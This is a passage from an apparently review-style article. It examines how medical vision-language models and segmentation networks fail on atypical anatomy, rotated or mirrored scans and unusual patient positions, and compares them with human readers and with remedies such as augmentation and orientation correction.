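| GPT-5 | 44% | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 82% | 81% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 50% | 67% | 57% |

The gains on atypical images prove little, because the prompt contained the correct answer. The losses on typical images are more informative. A model that relied on the image would have rejected the suggestion that a normal hand had six fingers, but GPT-5 scored only 42% on typical images. It still made some use of the image, because simply repeating the suggestion would have scored 0%.

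Doctors usually send a few lines about the patient with a scan request. If one sentence can halve a model's accuracy, an error in those lines could end up in the model's reading of the image. The researchers raise this risk for clinical use but did not test it with real referral notes.

The experiment does not show whether the vision encoder loses the detail that makes an image atypical or the language model overrides that detail after receiving it. Mayer and colleagues looked for evidence of lost detail in two models by reducing each image to a single list of 4,096 numbers and comparing the lists. For nine of the ten most common questions, at least one atypical image was closer to a typical image than typical images usually were to one another. This suggests that the encoders don't separate the two kinds well, but averaging over the whole image can also hide something as small as an extra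 finger.

The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and the largest Qwen3-VL to draw a box around each structure they had to count, such as a finger or kidney. If the models detected six fingers but answered "five" because that is the usual number, drawing boxes might have prevented the error. Gemini's boxes gave the right count for 83.7% of typical images and 9.9% of atypical ones. The bias toward the usual number evidently affects the boxes as well as the written answer.

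Mayer and colleagues caution that the box test doesn't measure how conventional detection or segmentation programs perform. General-purpose vision-language models still drew the boxes, and the researchers had changed only the form of the answer. A segmentation network can also label a missing organ, as Luo and colleagues found in patients after surgery, but a vision-language model's score on this benchmark can't predict how often a network such as TotalSegmentator would do so.

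### Looking at the image or recalling the anatomy

*Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) tests position more directly. Its benchmark, MIRP (Medical Imaging Relative Positioning), consists of 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans. Each question is whether one named structure is above, below, to the left of or to the right of another in the picture. The correct answer is "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

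The models were the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and three open models of about the same age (Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro). All four are now old, and newer models may do better.

In a normal slice, the organs are where a textbook would put them, so a correct answer doesn't show whether a model used the image. Wolf and colleagues therefore rotated and flipped the slices at random. For example, the liver is to the right of the stomach in the body, but a CT slice shows the patient's right side on the left of the image. The correct answer to "Is the liver to the right of the stomach in the image?" is therefore "no" for an unaltered slice and "yes" for a mirrored one. A model that relies on recalled anatomy gives the same answer both times, and over many rotations and flips it is right about half the time.

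All four models scored about 50% on unmarked slices. The researchers also checked how often the models' answers to questions about left and right matched normal anatomy instead of the picture.

| | Answer matches the picture | Answer matches normal anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-4o's answers matched normal anatomy three-quarters of the time, which suggests that it mostly relied on where organs usually are. It may instead have taken "left" and "right" to mean the patient's sides, as radiologists do, although Wolf and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models to base their answers on the image and not on anatomy. The overall score was also close to 50%, so the results for "above" and "below" must have been too, and the radiologists' convention can't explain those.

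The left–right results on unaltered slices fit the recall explanation less well. These slices show the patient's left and right reversed, so a model that relied only on recall should do clearly worse than chance. Wolf and colleagues report chance-level performance for every orientation except the two in which the picture's left and right match the patient's, where GPT-4o and Pixtral did better. Perhaps these models sometimes allowed for the reversal.

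The researchers then marked the two structures with numbers, letters or coloured dots. A question might now be "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" The markers helped GPT-4o and Pixtral only slightly, and the other two models little or not at all. GPT-4o and Pixtral improved much more when the researchers left out the names and asked only whether A was below B. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to over 85% with letters, and Pixtral's to over 75% with dots.

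GPT-4o could evidently find two letters on a CT slice and compare their positions, but it usually didn't make full use of this ability when the question also named the organs. Both versions used the same image and markers, so the names must have caused the difference. This is the clearest evidence in either study that words can make a model rely on recall at the expense of the image. The result doesn't show that GPT-4o could find an unmarked kidney, because a printed letter is much easier to recognise than an organ.

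Recall of anatomy explains less of the errors made by Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro. Both also did poorly at comparing the positions of markers on a blank white picture, which has no anatomy to recall, so they seem to have had trouble with relative positions in general.

MIRP changes the orientation of the image. The patients' organs were presumably in the usual arrangement, since nobody selected the scans for unusual anatomy. A model that fails on MIRP would probably also miss mirrored organs, because a flipped slice looks much like one from a patient with situs inversus, but Wolf and colleagues did not test scans from such patients.

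### Heat maps and average anatomy

If a model relies on where anatomy and disease usually appear, its heat maps might show that. Researchers at IIIT Hyderabad in India checked this for chest X-rays, according to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* on the technology site iXBT. They compared heat maps from four models with the areas radiologists had marked as diseased, and with simple templates showing each disease's average location.

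For typical cases, the models' heat maps were no more accurate than the templates. This result is hard to interpret because when a disease is in its usual place, a model that has found it and a model that has guessed will highlight the same area. Only cases with the disease in an unusual place can show the difference. In those cases, the heat maps of two models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, followed the image. The other two, LLaVA-Med and LLaVA, did not show this.

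So at least some vision-language models can locate a finding in an unexpected place, which means they do not always fall back on the average. However, only the location of the disease was unusual, not the patient's anatomy. MedGemma also scored only 33.0% on atypical images in AdversarialAnatomyBench, so highlighting the right area evidently does not guarantee the right answer.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with both kinds of heat map. It compared vision-language models' heat maps with radiologists' markings on two sets of over 600 chest X-rays each. The heat maps overlapped with the marked areas no better than with areas the researchers had shifted or placed at random. The researchers also hid small patches of each image to see which ones changed the model's answer. They conclude that the heat maps are reassuring but not faithful. Two ordinary classifiers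 trained on chest X-rays passed the same tests, so the tests were not impossible.

The two audits differ on whether heat maps can follow the image, perhaps because they used different models, images or scoring methods. Heat maps are therefore weak evidence of whether a model used the image.

*Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2026) tested location more directly by asking models to locate diseases on chest X-rays. GPT-4 did well with diseases that always occur in the same place but had trouble with those that can occur anywhere. A model that simply gave each disease's usual location would produce this pattern, though diseases that vary in location may also just be harder to find.

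### Questions that need no image

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) argues that a model can sometimes answer a question about an X-ray correctly without using the X-ray. This can happen if the wording of a question hints at the answer or if one answer is much more common than the other.

Accuracy on such questions is therefore poor evidence of how well a model reads images. The paper's three human readers scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, so the questions were not easy even for people.

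AdversarialAnatomyBench avoids this problem better than most tests. Each question has one answer for typical anatomy and another for atypical anatomy, so a model without the image can't do well on both halves. MIRP has the same safeguard because it flips and rotates the slices.

### Poor results on ordinary X-rays

There is good reason to doubt that the models can read even ordinary scans, so unusual anatomy may not explain their errors. Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026) reports on a study in the journal *Emergency Radiology* in which GPT-5 read frontal X-rays of the wrist. The researchers took 396 images from MURA, a public Stanford collection, and asked only whether each showed a fracture. Two orthopaedic surgeons had agreed on the correct answers.

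GPT-5 missed 83 of 170 fractures (51.2% sensitivity) and wrongly reported a fracture in 59 of 200 wrists without one (70.5% specificity). Its overall accuracy was 61.6%. These figures exclude 26 images for which it gave no clear answer, and counting those as errors lowers its accuracy to 57.6%.

The test was harder than clinical practice in some ways. GPT-5 saw one view of each wrist and had no information about symptoms, while a doctor would normally have more than one view and know the patient's symptoms. The test also covered only one version of the model, one prompt and one bone, and general-purpose models have done considerably better in some tests on other bones. But GPT-5 found only about half of the fractures, even though the images weren't chosen for unusual anatomy or an unusual position.

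Other general-purpose models have had trouble with ordinary images. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with a convolutional network trained on children's wrist X-rays. The network did better than all three on a test set of 500 wrists with a fracture and 500 without. These models are older than GPT-5, so the result mainly shows that their broad training did not make up for the lack of training on the task.

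The most extreme failure occurred without any unusual positioning. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, 432 of which showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the medical model HuatuoGPT answered "no" for all 432. For one of these X-rays, a standard PA view, HuatuoGPT's response described well-expanded lungs and no shift in the structures in the middle of the chest. MedGemma and Lingshu identified the collapsed lung in the same image.

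If a model always answers "no" when asked about pneumothorax, it will miss one in a trauma patient lying on his back, but his position isn't the cause. Attributing the error to position requires evidence that the same model finds the same injury when the patient is in a normal position.

Relying too much on usual anatomy explains only part of the results on AdversarialAnatomyBench. The models also got 29% of the typical images wrong, even though the standard answer is correct for all of them. This weakness can't cause those errors, so the models must have misread the images or the questions.

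Poor vision alone doesn't explain the gap, however. A model that misread fingers at random would answer "seven" or "four" about as often as "five", but the models in the study overwhelmingly gave the standard answer. The most likely explanation is a combination of poor vision and reliance on an anatomical prior. When a model gets little usable information from an image, relying on the prior is reasonable, as Bayes' rule would recommend for a blurred scan. The prior gives the correct answer for typical patients, which hides the model's poor vision, and the wrong answer for atypical ones.

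GPT-4o's results on MIRP show that a model's prior about anatomy can override the image even when the information is easy to see. The letters were on the slice in both versions of the question, and GPT-4o could compare them well, but its accuracy fell when the question named the organs. Better vision alone would probably not have prevented those errors.

### Newer models

AdversarialAnatomyBench covers models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, both from 2025, and MIRP covers models about a year older. *Performance of multimodal large language models* tests newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on 3,746 X-rays for bone tumours rather than on unusual anatomy or position. None of these studies includes a model released since mid-2026, so they do not settle how current models perform.

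Rerunning AdversarialAnatomyBench on a current model would be easy because the images, questions and code are public, but for the same reason, newer models may have been trained on the images and answers. A rerun would also provide little evidence about mirrored organs unless someone added more images of them. The benchmark has only four, so a single lucky guess changes the score on them by 25 percentage points. Even with 40 images, the margin of error for a model that got half of them right would be about 15 percentage points in either direction.

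## Do people cope better, and is common sense the reason?

The studies of turned hands and of hearts scanned in prone patients measured how much accuracy models lose, but not how much people would lose on the same images. The most direct comparison between people and models uses everyday objects. Researchers have also tested radiologists on upside-down X-rays.

### Everyday objects in unusual poses

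Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on turned tractors and park benches, but they didn't test any people. They looked through the best network's errors and judged that a person would have avoided some, such as mistaking a cannon turned by 90° for a harp. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) then gave 24 students in Finland and a dozen AI models the same images to identify.

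The team made images of 51 objects from 3D computer models, without any background that might help identify the object. Each question offered two names, so guessing would be right half the time. In the timed test, an object appeared for 40 or 150 milliseconds, and then a flickering checkerboard replaced it to interrupt further visual processing. Afterwards the students saw the same images with no time limit and spent about two seconds on each.

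| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The gap is larger than it looks because guessing raises low scores more than high ones. If a viewer recognises a share r of the objects and guesses the rest, the accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2, so r is twice the accuracy minus 1. By that formula, people with unlimited time recognised about 98% of the rotated objects, people with 40 ms about 40%, and the five networks about 34%.

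The choice of images was somewhat unfair to the networks. Ollikka and colleagues picked the poses using another network, EfficientNet, and nearly half of the rotated images were ones it had got wrong. On the rest, the five networks averaged 80.0% while people were still close to 100%, so the selection explains only part of the gap. The artificial look of the images doesn't explain the gap, since the networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned by no more than 10°.

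Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that it may have trained on more images or more rotated objects, or that it benefited from reading the two names before answering. It may also have seen these objects in training, because the 3D models were available online. All the AI models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from it what current ones can do. Gemini's result does show that a model can do well on this test without anyone having designed it to reason about poses.

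People given 40 ms to view each image scored about as well as the five networks but made different mistakes. The researchers measured how often two viewers were both right or both wrong on the same image, beyond what chance would produce. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of images by chance. The networks' errors overlapped significantly more with one another's than with people's. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people got it right even at 40 ms. Many people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the networks did not. The researchers conclude that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details, although they base this on looking at examples and did not vary shape and texture separately.

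### Mental rotation

The extra time that people need for turned objects fits a much older finding. In a 1971 experiment that Abbas and Deny describe, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people to compare two three-dimensional shapes shown at different angles. The time they took to answer rose in a straight line with the angle between the shapes:

time = a + b × angle

Here a is the time needed when the shapes are aligned, and b is the extra time per degree. Psychologists call the process mental rotation, because it looks as if people turn one shape in their minds until it lines up with the other. In 1985, Pierre Jolicoeur found a similar relationship when people named everyday objects that were not upright.

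If people do turn the shape in their minds, they generate the in-between views that a network would need in its training set. Perin and Deny's networks failed on a withheld pose unless training included other poses close to it. The networks in the object study also run a fixed number of steps for every image, so they can't spend longer on a harder one.

A straight line on a graph doesn't prove that anything in the mind rotates, though. Ollikka and colleagues list other reasons extra time might help. The brain may need longer to gather enough evidence from a noisy picture, later visual areas may send signals back to earlier ones, or people may move their eyes to examine different parts of the object. Eye movements probably can't explain the improvement from 40 to 150 ms, because that is too little time to make them.

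Mental rotation could help with an upside-down film or a patient who has rolled over, but not with mirrored organs, because no rotation turns a normal body into its mirror image. It also can't undo the movement of a single arm.

### Radiologists and upside-down X-rays

Students recognise a turned bicycle partly because they have seen bicycles all their lives. People learn to read X-rays as adults, so researchers can compare beginners with experts.

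In *Inversion effects in the expert classification of mammograms and faces*, Chin, Evans and colleagues (2018) tested 11 radiologists with an average of 18 years' experience and 10 residents (doctors in training) with an average of three. Each person saw 20 mammograms (breast X-rays), both upright and upside down. Half of the mammograms showed subtle signs of cancer. Participants saw each image for one second, then judged it normal or abnormal. For comparison, they also judged whether upright and upside-down faces were happy or neutral.

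The researchers scored the answers with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images the reader calls abnormal, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal images the reader calls abnormal. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reader who guesses has a d′ of 0, and one with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. The percentages in the table are overall accuracies calculated from the published rates.

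| | Mammograms, upright | Mammograms, upside down | Faces, upright | Faces, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced radiologists | 1.25 (70%) | 0.99 (67%) | 2.50 (88%) | 1.36 (72%) |
| Residents | 0.46 (59%) | 0.79 (64%) | 2.18 (82%) | 1.33 (73%) |

Both groups did much worse on upside-down faces. Only the experienced radiologists did significantly worse on upside-down mammograms, and across all 21 readers the drop in performance grew with years of experience. Chin and colleagues take this as evidence that experts learn to see a mammogram as a whole, as most people see a face, and that turning the image upside down disrupts this way of seeing.

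However, the effect on mammograms is small. The experts lost about three percentage points of accuracy, and each reader saw only ten images of each kind in each orientation. More than half of the difference between the two groups comes from the residents, who scored higher on upside-down mammograms than on upright ones, probably by chance.

*Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. The study showed films for 200 or 500 ms to 16 radiologists and 18 final-year medical students in Tübingen, Germany. The radiologists did better on upright films than on upside-down ones, and the extra 300 ms helped them only with upright films. The students did no better than guessing in any condition.

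The result for extra time is less certain than the result for orientation because the 200 ms and 500 ms tests used different films, and everyone took the 500 ms test first. An earlier study that Bilalić and colleagues describe found that longer viewing helped with both orientations, but it had only three readers.

In another experiment, a red star marked a spot before the film appeared, and the readers only had to decide whether a nodule (a small round growth) was there. Turning the film upside down made no difference to either group, and even the students did better than chance. A nodule looks much the same either way up, so orientation seems to matter mainly when a reader has to take in how the parts of the chest fit together.

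These findings show that part of radiologists' skill depends on the orientation they trained on. That makes human experts more like networks than the results for everyday objects suggest. The findings don't show that radiologists make many mistakes on upside-down films at work, where they have more than a second to look and can turn the film around.

### What common sense would mean for a scan

Davis and Marcus's 2015 review, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses knowledge that nobody bothers to state. For example, if someone sticks a pin into a carrot, the hole is in the carrot and not in the pin. Most people work this out from a general idea of what happens when a sharp object goes into a softer one, rather than having learned it as a separate fact.

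Programmers struggle to decide how general to make the rule. It should cover a nail in wood and a spade in soil, but not a pin in water, which leaves no lasting hole. Davis and Marcus also point out that such conclusions are plausible rather than certain, and that rare situations are a persistent problem because there are so many different ones. A program can handle the common cases well and still fail on a large share of all cases.

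They also give an example from vision. A viewer looking at a photograph of a kitchen assumes that the tap has a hot water knob hidden behind the dish rack, because the cold one is visible. The viewer uses general knowledge to fill in something the image doesn't show.

Their review doesn't discuss medical scans, but the idea carries over. For a scan in an unfamiliar position, common sense would include at least three pieces of knowledge:

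- Arms have joints, so a forearm can lie beside the abdomen, across it or above the head and still be the same forearm.
- Organs stay connected, so a small patch labelled "spleen" on the far side of the abdomen is probably a mistake.
- A turned body is the same body, so if the patient rolls over, the liver goes with him.

These are rules of thumb. A severe injury can split a spleen in two, and a reader with common sense would accept that if the image clearly showed it. Knowing a rule matters because a person can apply it to an arrangement they have never seen, which they could not do just by remembering one scan of a patient with lowered arms.

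When AI makes an error on an oddly positioned patient, many people's first reaction is that it lacks common sense. Marcus and Davis make this case about AI in general in their essay *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*. They argue that developers can correct any one mistake, but new ones keep turning up because the models don't understand how objects sit and move in space. They doubt that more data alone will produce this understanding. Their examples use models from 2024 and earlier, so those examples are weak evidence about current models.

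### Three rival explanations

The same errors might have more specific causes. The network may have trained on too few images of the kind it gets wrong. Its design may lack equivariance to rotation, so rotating the image is not guaranteed to rotate the answer to match. Or its anatomical prior may outweigh what the image shows. These explanations lead to partly different predictions.

| Explanation | Adding examples | Turning the whole image | Moving one limb |
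|---|---|---|---|
| No common sense | Helps with similar arrangements but not with new ones | Causes errors unless training included turned images | Causes errors in any arrangement far from the training examples |
| Too few such images | Helps, and enough variety closes the gap | Causes errors until training includes turned images | Causes errors until training includes enough limb positions |
| No built-in symmetry | Helps, but may have to be repeated for each kind of object | Causes errors that a design with built-in rotation would avoid | Causes errors that built-in rotation would not prevent |
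| Prior outweighs evidence | Helps if unusual cases become common enough to change what the model expects | Produces answers that fit the usual layout instead of the picture | Causes few errors for organs that stay in their usual places |

The explanations in the top two rows are hard to tell apart. Both predict that a network will fail on arrangements it wasn't trained on and improve on those that developers add. They differ only on whether varied examples eventually help with arrangements left out of the training data. If they do, general knowledge of bodies may be what a network learns from enough variety.

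### What happens when developers add examples

Several results support the explanation that networks fail on unfamiliar positions because they have seen too few images of them. Fok and colleagues' collarbone network lost almost no accuracy on turned chests after training on synthetic X-rays at every angle, and a bone-age model trained on rotated hands was accurate on them. Neither model needed explicit knowledge of how bodies work.

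In Abbas and Deny's tests, the networks trained on the most images generally lost the least accuracy on unusual poses. But the best network, trained on 300 million images, beat networks trained on 3.6 billion, probably in part because its developers had rotated many of its training images. Those added examples helped most with the exact change they showed. The network became very robust to rotated images, but it still lost accuracy when an object turned in depth, or when an object turned and its background stayed upright.

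Davis and Marcus would expect both that limited benefit and the failure of Perin and Deny's networks on the withheld digit pose. The symmetry explanation also fits both results, since a network with rotation built in would not have to learn about each digit separately.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It tested models that had learned from many views of natural scenes on a standard test of three-dimensional shape perception. The models matched people's accuracy without training on the test, and their responses also predicted which items people would get wrong and how long people would take. This suggests that models can learn a general grasp of shape from different viewpoints if they are given the right kind of examples. The study did not test medical scans, and recognising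 a shape from a new angle is easier in one respect than recognising a body whose limbs have moved, because the shape stays the same.

Developers can generate many of the missing X-ray views by computer. *FleXray* (2026) describes a program that makes synthetic X-rays from CT scans and varies the viewing angle by up to 180° either way around one axis and 30° around another. This is a much wider range than the 20° turns in the collarbone study. But changing the viewing angle doesn't change the patient's pose, so it adds no examples of a bent elbow or a lowered arm.

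Mayer and colleagues added two solved examples to their prompts, but this did little to overcome the strong priors of vision-language models. Training on thousands of examples is a much stronger intervention, so training on more atypical anatomy might still work.

### What happens when the whole image turns

The upside-down hand is the clearest case of an error caused by rotating the whole image. Too few upside-down examples in training can explain it, and so can a model without built-in rotational symmetry. Either adding examples or building in the symmetry might fix it.

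A strong prior explains the bone-age model's errors less well. If the model had defaulted to a typical age when the hands were upside down, its average prediction should have stayed about the same, but it fell by about three years. Unless the children in its training set were much younger than those in the test, the model was still using the turned images but estimating age from them incorrectly.

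GPT-4o's main problem seems to have been its prior about normal anatomy, since its left–right answers in Wolf and colleagues' test matched normal anatomy much more often than they matched the picture. Neither a shortage of turned images nor a missing symmetry directly predicts errors that favour normal anatomy so strongly.

Sensitivity to image rotation explains only some of the errors in Rangnekar and colleagues' heart study. Rotating the images to the standard alignment helped two of the models, but one of those two still did worse on prone patients. Rotating an image also cannot move the heart back to where it lies in a supine patient.

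The object studies can't show whether a network with built-in rotation would do better. Ollikka and colleagues note that convolutional networks and transformers had similar trouble with turned objects, but neither design has rotation built in.

### What happens when one limb moves

Moving a single limb would be the most informative test, because equivariance to rotation covers only changes that turn the whole image together. If a patient lowers one arm, the arm turns around the shoulder while the liver and spine stay put, so a network that handles rotated images perfectly could still fail.

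This is also where knowledge of joints would save the most training data. Suppose the shoulders, elbows and wrists can each take five positions. Those six joints allow 5⁶ = 15,625 arrangements of the arms, and a network that had to see each one would need at least that many examples. A person who knows that the joints move separately has to know only 6 × 5 = 30 joint positions and can work out the arrangements from those.

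Nobody seems to have run this test on a trauma scan. In the closest result, from Martire and colleagues, TotalSegmentator still outlined the lungs well in upright patients with lowered arms. This is only weak evidence against the idea that any unfamiliar arrangement of the body causes errors, because lungs are easy to outline. It fits the explanation based on priors, since the lungs were still roughly in their usual place.

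If lowering the arms made a network mislabel a liver that hadn't moved, a prior about the liver's location couldn't explain the error. The network would have to be reacting to the arms themselves or to the streaks they cause, much as the whole-image model in the pig study reacted to missing neighbouring organs.

Suitable images exist for at least one joint, the wrist. For *Wrist bone segmentation in X-ray images using CT-based simulations* (2025), researchers in the UK scanned 22 people with the wrist straight and then bent as far as it would go in four directions. They kept 107 of the 110 scans and labelled ten bones in each. With scans like these, a team could train a network only on straight wrists and test it on bent ones. They could then add wrists bent in two of the directions to the training set and see whether the network also improved on the other two. If it did, that would suggest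 it had learned something general about how the bones move. Improvement only on the directions in the training set would support Davis and Marcus.

Examples like the wrist scans can also take a lot of work to collect. A computer can turn a finished CT scan to any angle, but to get these images the researchers had to scan each person five times, with a foam support holding the wrist in place.

### Experience and general knowledge in people

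The strongest objection to the common-sense explanation is that people don't read scans by common sense alone. The students in Tübingen knew that an upside-down chest is still a chest, but they could only guess whether a film was abnormal, even when it was upright. The experienced radiologists could tell at a glance, but less well when the film was upside down. They had learned from thousands of images in one orientation, much as a network does.

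People and models also share the bias towards normal anatomy. The three medical students in Mayer and colleagues' study made far fewer errors than GPT-5, getting 17% of the atypical images wrong. In about 69% of those errors, they gave the answer for typical anatomy, compared with about 88% for GPT-5.

That smaller number of errors is the best argument on the other side. The students had probably seen few patients with fused kidneys or extra fingers, and none had finished medical school, but they answered most of the atypical questions correctly, so experience with such images can hardly explain their results. Someone who can count doesn't need to have seen a six-fingered hand to count six fingers, and someone who has read that kidneys can fuse may recognise fused kidneys on a scan. Davis and Marcus use "common sense" to mean this application of general knowledge to new cases.

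The two arguments concern different tasks, so they don't really conflict. Spotting a subtle tumour in a second depends on trained perception, while counting fingers or deciding which way the heart points, without time pressure, depends much more on general knowledge. Most of the questions on atypical anatomy were of the second kind, so the students' success is weak evidence of how well they would find a fracture in an oddly positioned patient.

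Time may also be part of the students' advantage. In the object study, people needed more than a glance to recognise unusual poses. More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5 on atypical images, perhaps because a model usually uses the extra time to generate text, while a person who is unsure can look at the hand again.

### What the term explains

"Lack of common sense" is only a label when a more specific cause explains the error and suggests a remedy. For example, the bone-age model evidently didn't treat an upside-down hand as the same hand, but saying so only restates the failure. A shortage of rotated training images is a more useful explanation because it suggests adding more of them. The label also doesn't explain why a hip classifier recognises the scanner instead of the fracture, since knowing how bodies move would not have made the scanner a less useful clue.

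Some errors do not come from a lack of common sense. Many of the collapsed lungs that Annalise CXR missed in supine trauma patients were probably not visible on the films.

Common sense explains more when a model has the necessary ability but doesn't use it. GPT-4o could usually tell whether one letter on a CT slice was below another, but it did much worse when the question also named the organs. A person who knows that organs turn with the body would rely on the letters instead of the usual anatomical layout. "An overly strong prior" describes this error more precisely, but the common sense to know when the usual layout no longer applies would have corrected it.

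The obvious hip fracture that the Adelaide model missed may be a similar case. A bone is one solid piece, so a clear break in its outer edge means it is broken, however smooth the inner edge looks. If the model relied on the inner edge, which is only a guess, it failed to make that inference. But more training images of badly displaced fractures might have prevented the error just as well.

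## Can training or image correction make position irrelevant?

Hospitals have few scans of unfamiliar positions, so developers often create them by altering ordinary scans. They can also turn an image upright before a model processes it, build rotation into the network's design, or simulate patients from new angles. All four methods can help when an image is rotated, but none has yet been shown to help when an arm is bent.

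### Augmentation and the left–right problem

During training, software can randomly turn, flip or stretch each scan and make the same change to the expert's outlines, so the altered copy needs no new labelling. This can work well, as it did for the collarbone network trained on synthetic X-rays at many angles.

Flipping scans has a drawback when labels distinguish left from right. On a standard CT slice, the right kidney is on the left of the picture, near the liver. If the software flips the slice, the kidney and its outline move to the right of the picture, but the label remains "right kidney". If the software flips half of the scans, each label appears equally often on both sides, and the model learns that the side of the picture is unrelated to the label.

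The model can still identify the right kidney in a flipped scan, because the kidney is near the liver in both the original and the flipped version. Isensee, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) write in *Scaling nnU-Net for CBCT Segmentation* that such clues usually prevent flipping from causing problems in nnU-Net, which flips scans along all three axes by default. A jaw has few of these clues, because its left half looks much like its right. The team found this in a competition to label 42 structures, including individual teeth, in dental CT scans.

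| Flipping during training | Dice, 63 scans with a full view | HD95, same 63 scans | Dice, all 480 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along all three axes | 0.74 | 25.0 | 0.82 |
| Not left to right | 0.91 | 9.8 | 0.86 |

Turning off left–right flipping made a large difference on the full-view scans. The other two flips seem to have been useful, since turning them off as well lowered the Dice score on these scans from 0.91 to 0.89 in a version with longer training and larger image blocks.

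The problem also occurs outside the jaw. Wasserthal and colleagues removed flipping from TotalSegmentator's training because the model could not properly tell left structures from right ones. *TotalSegmentator MRI* (2024) gives the same reason for removing it, and *VIBESegmentator* (2024), which describes another MRI model, reports turning it off to prevent left-right swaps. These models cover the trunk, where the liver should show which side is which. One possible explanation for the confusion is that nnU-Net trains on blocks cut from a scan, and a block around the hip may not include the liver.

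A model that names kidneys by their neighbours would also mislabel them in a patient with situs inversus, calling the left kidney "right" because it is near the liver. Developers could avoid this by swapping the "left" and "right" labels whenever they flip a training scan, so that the flipped copy is a correctly labelled example of mirrored anatomy. But if a hospital saved an ordinary scan with left and right reversed, a model trained this way would label every paired organ with the wrong side.

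Whether flipping helps also depends on the task. In heart ultrasound, *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) found that flipping improved a model that judged image quality but not one that outlined parts of the heart. The paper suggests this is because flipped hearts are anatomically incorrect, which matters more for outlining. For rotation, *GMR-Conv* (2025) reports that training on images turned by up to 180° in either direction improved a standard network's performance on turned images but could make it less accurate on the originals.

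None of these changes produces an arm across the chest. If R is a rotation or a flip, then for any two points x and y in the body

|Rx − Ry| = |x − y|

so the distance between them stays the same. A wrist that lies 50 cm from the breastbone in the original scan is still 50 cm away in every turned or flipped copy. With the arm across the chest, it would be a few centimetres away.

Elastic deformation stretches an image like a rubber sheet, which changes the distances between points. *VIBESegmentator* used it to make its training set between 4 and 500 times larger, depending on how many labelled scans were available. But a smooth stretch keeps neighbouring points together, so a hand resting against the thigh stays against it. Stretching can vary the shape of an arm or a liver, but it can't move the hand onto the chest.

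### Turning the image upright first

A developer can use a separate program to rotate each scan to a standard orientation before it reaches the model, instead of training the model on every orientation. Jakubicek and colleagues built such a program for CT scans of the spine. It identifies the scan's orientation from the 24 that quarter turns can produce, then rotates the scan so that the patient lies head first on their back.

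The team turned each of 492 scans all 24 ways and kept a fifth of the scans for testing, which gave about 2,360 test images. A network that processed the whole volume was right 98.63% of the time. A second network, which used flat images made by projecting the volume along each of its three axes, was right 99.55% of the time and got about 11 images wrong.

Many of the errors came from scans that covered only a short stretch of the body, such as part of the chest. Such a scan may include neither the skull nor the pelvis, so it has fewer landmarks to show which end is nearer the head. Metal implants also caused errors. Whole-body trauma scans should at least avoid the problem of limited coverage.

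Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues built similar tools for X-rays, described in *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (2025). One model sorts X-rays into seven categories by body part. The other identifies the view of a chest X-ray (AP, PA or lateral) and whether the image is upright, upside down or on its side.

These models are useful because the information stored with an image is often wrong. Two radiologists corrected the body-part label on 3.9% of the films from one hospital and 12.8% of those from another. The body-part model was right on 98.5% of 91,490 films from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. On 87,510 chest films from another outside hospital, the second model identified the view correctly in 98.5% of cases and the rotation in more than 99.9%.

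The rotation result comes from films that the researchers rotated themselves in exact quarter-turns. Their discussion gives a lower figure, 99.3%, for the same hospital. This may be the result for the films as the hospital had stored them, though the paper doesn't state this. The difference matters in practice because nearly all films are already upright. If 1 film in 1,000 is turned, and a program wrongly turns 1 upright film in 1,000, it will make about as many films wrong as it corrects.

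Both tools also correct only quarter-turns. Neither has a category for a mirrored image or for a patient who lies tilted by 30°. If a patient lies on his back with one arm across his chest, the correct output is "upright", so the program passes the scan on unchanged and the next model still has to handle the arm. The same is true of a stomach that has slipped into the chest or a heart that has shifted because the patient is lying face down.

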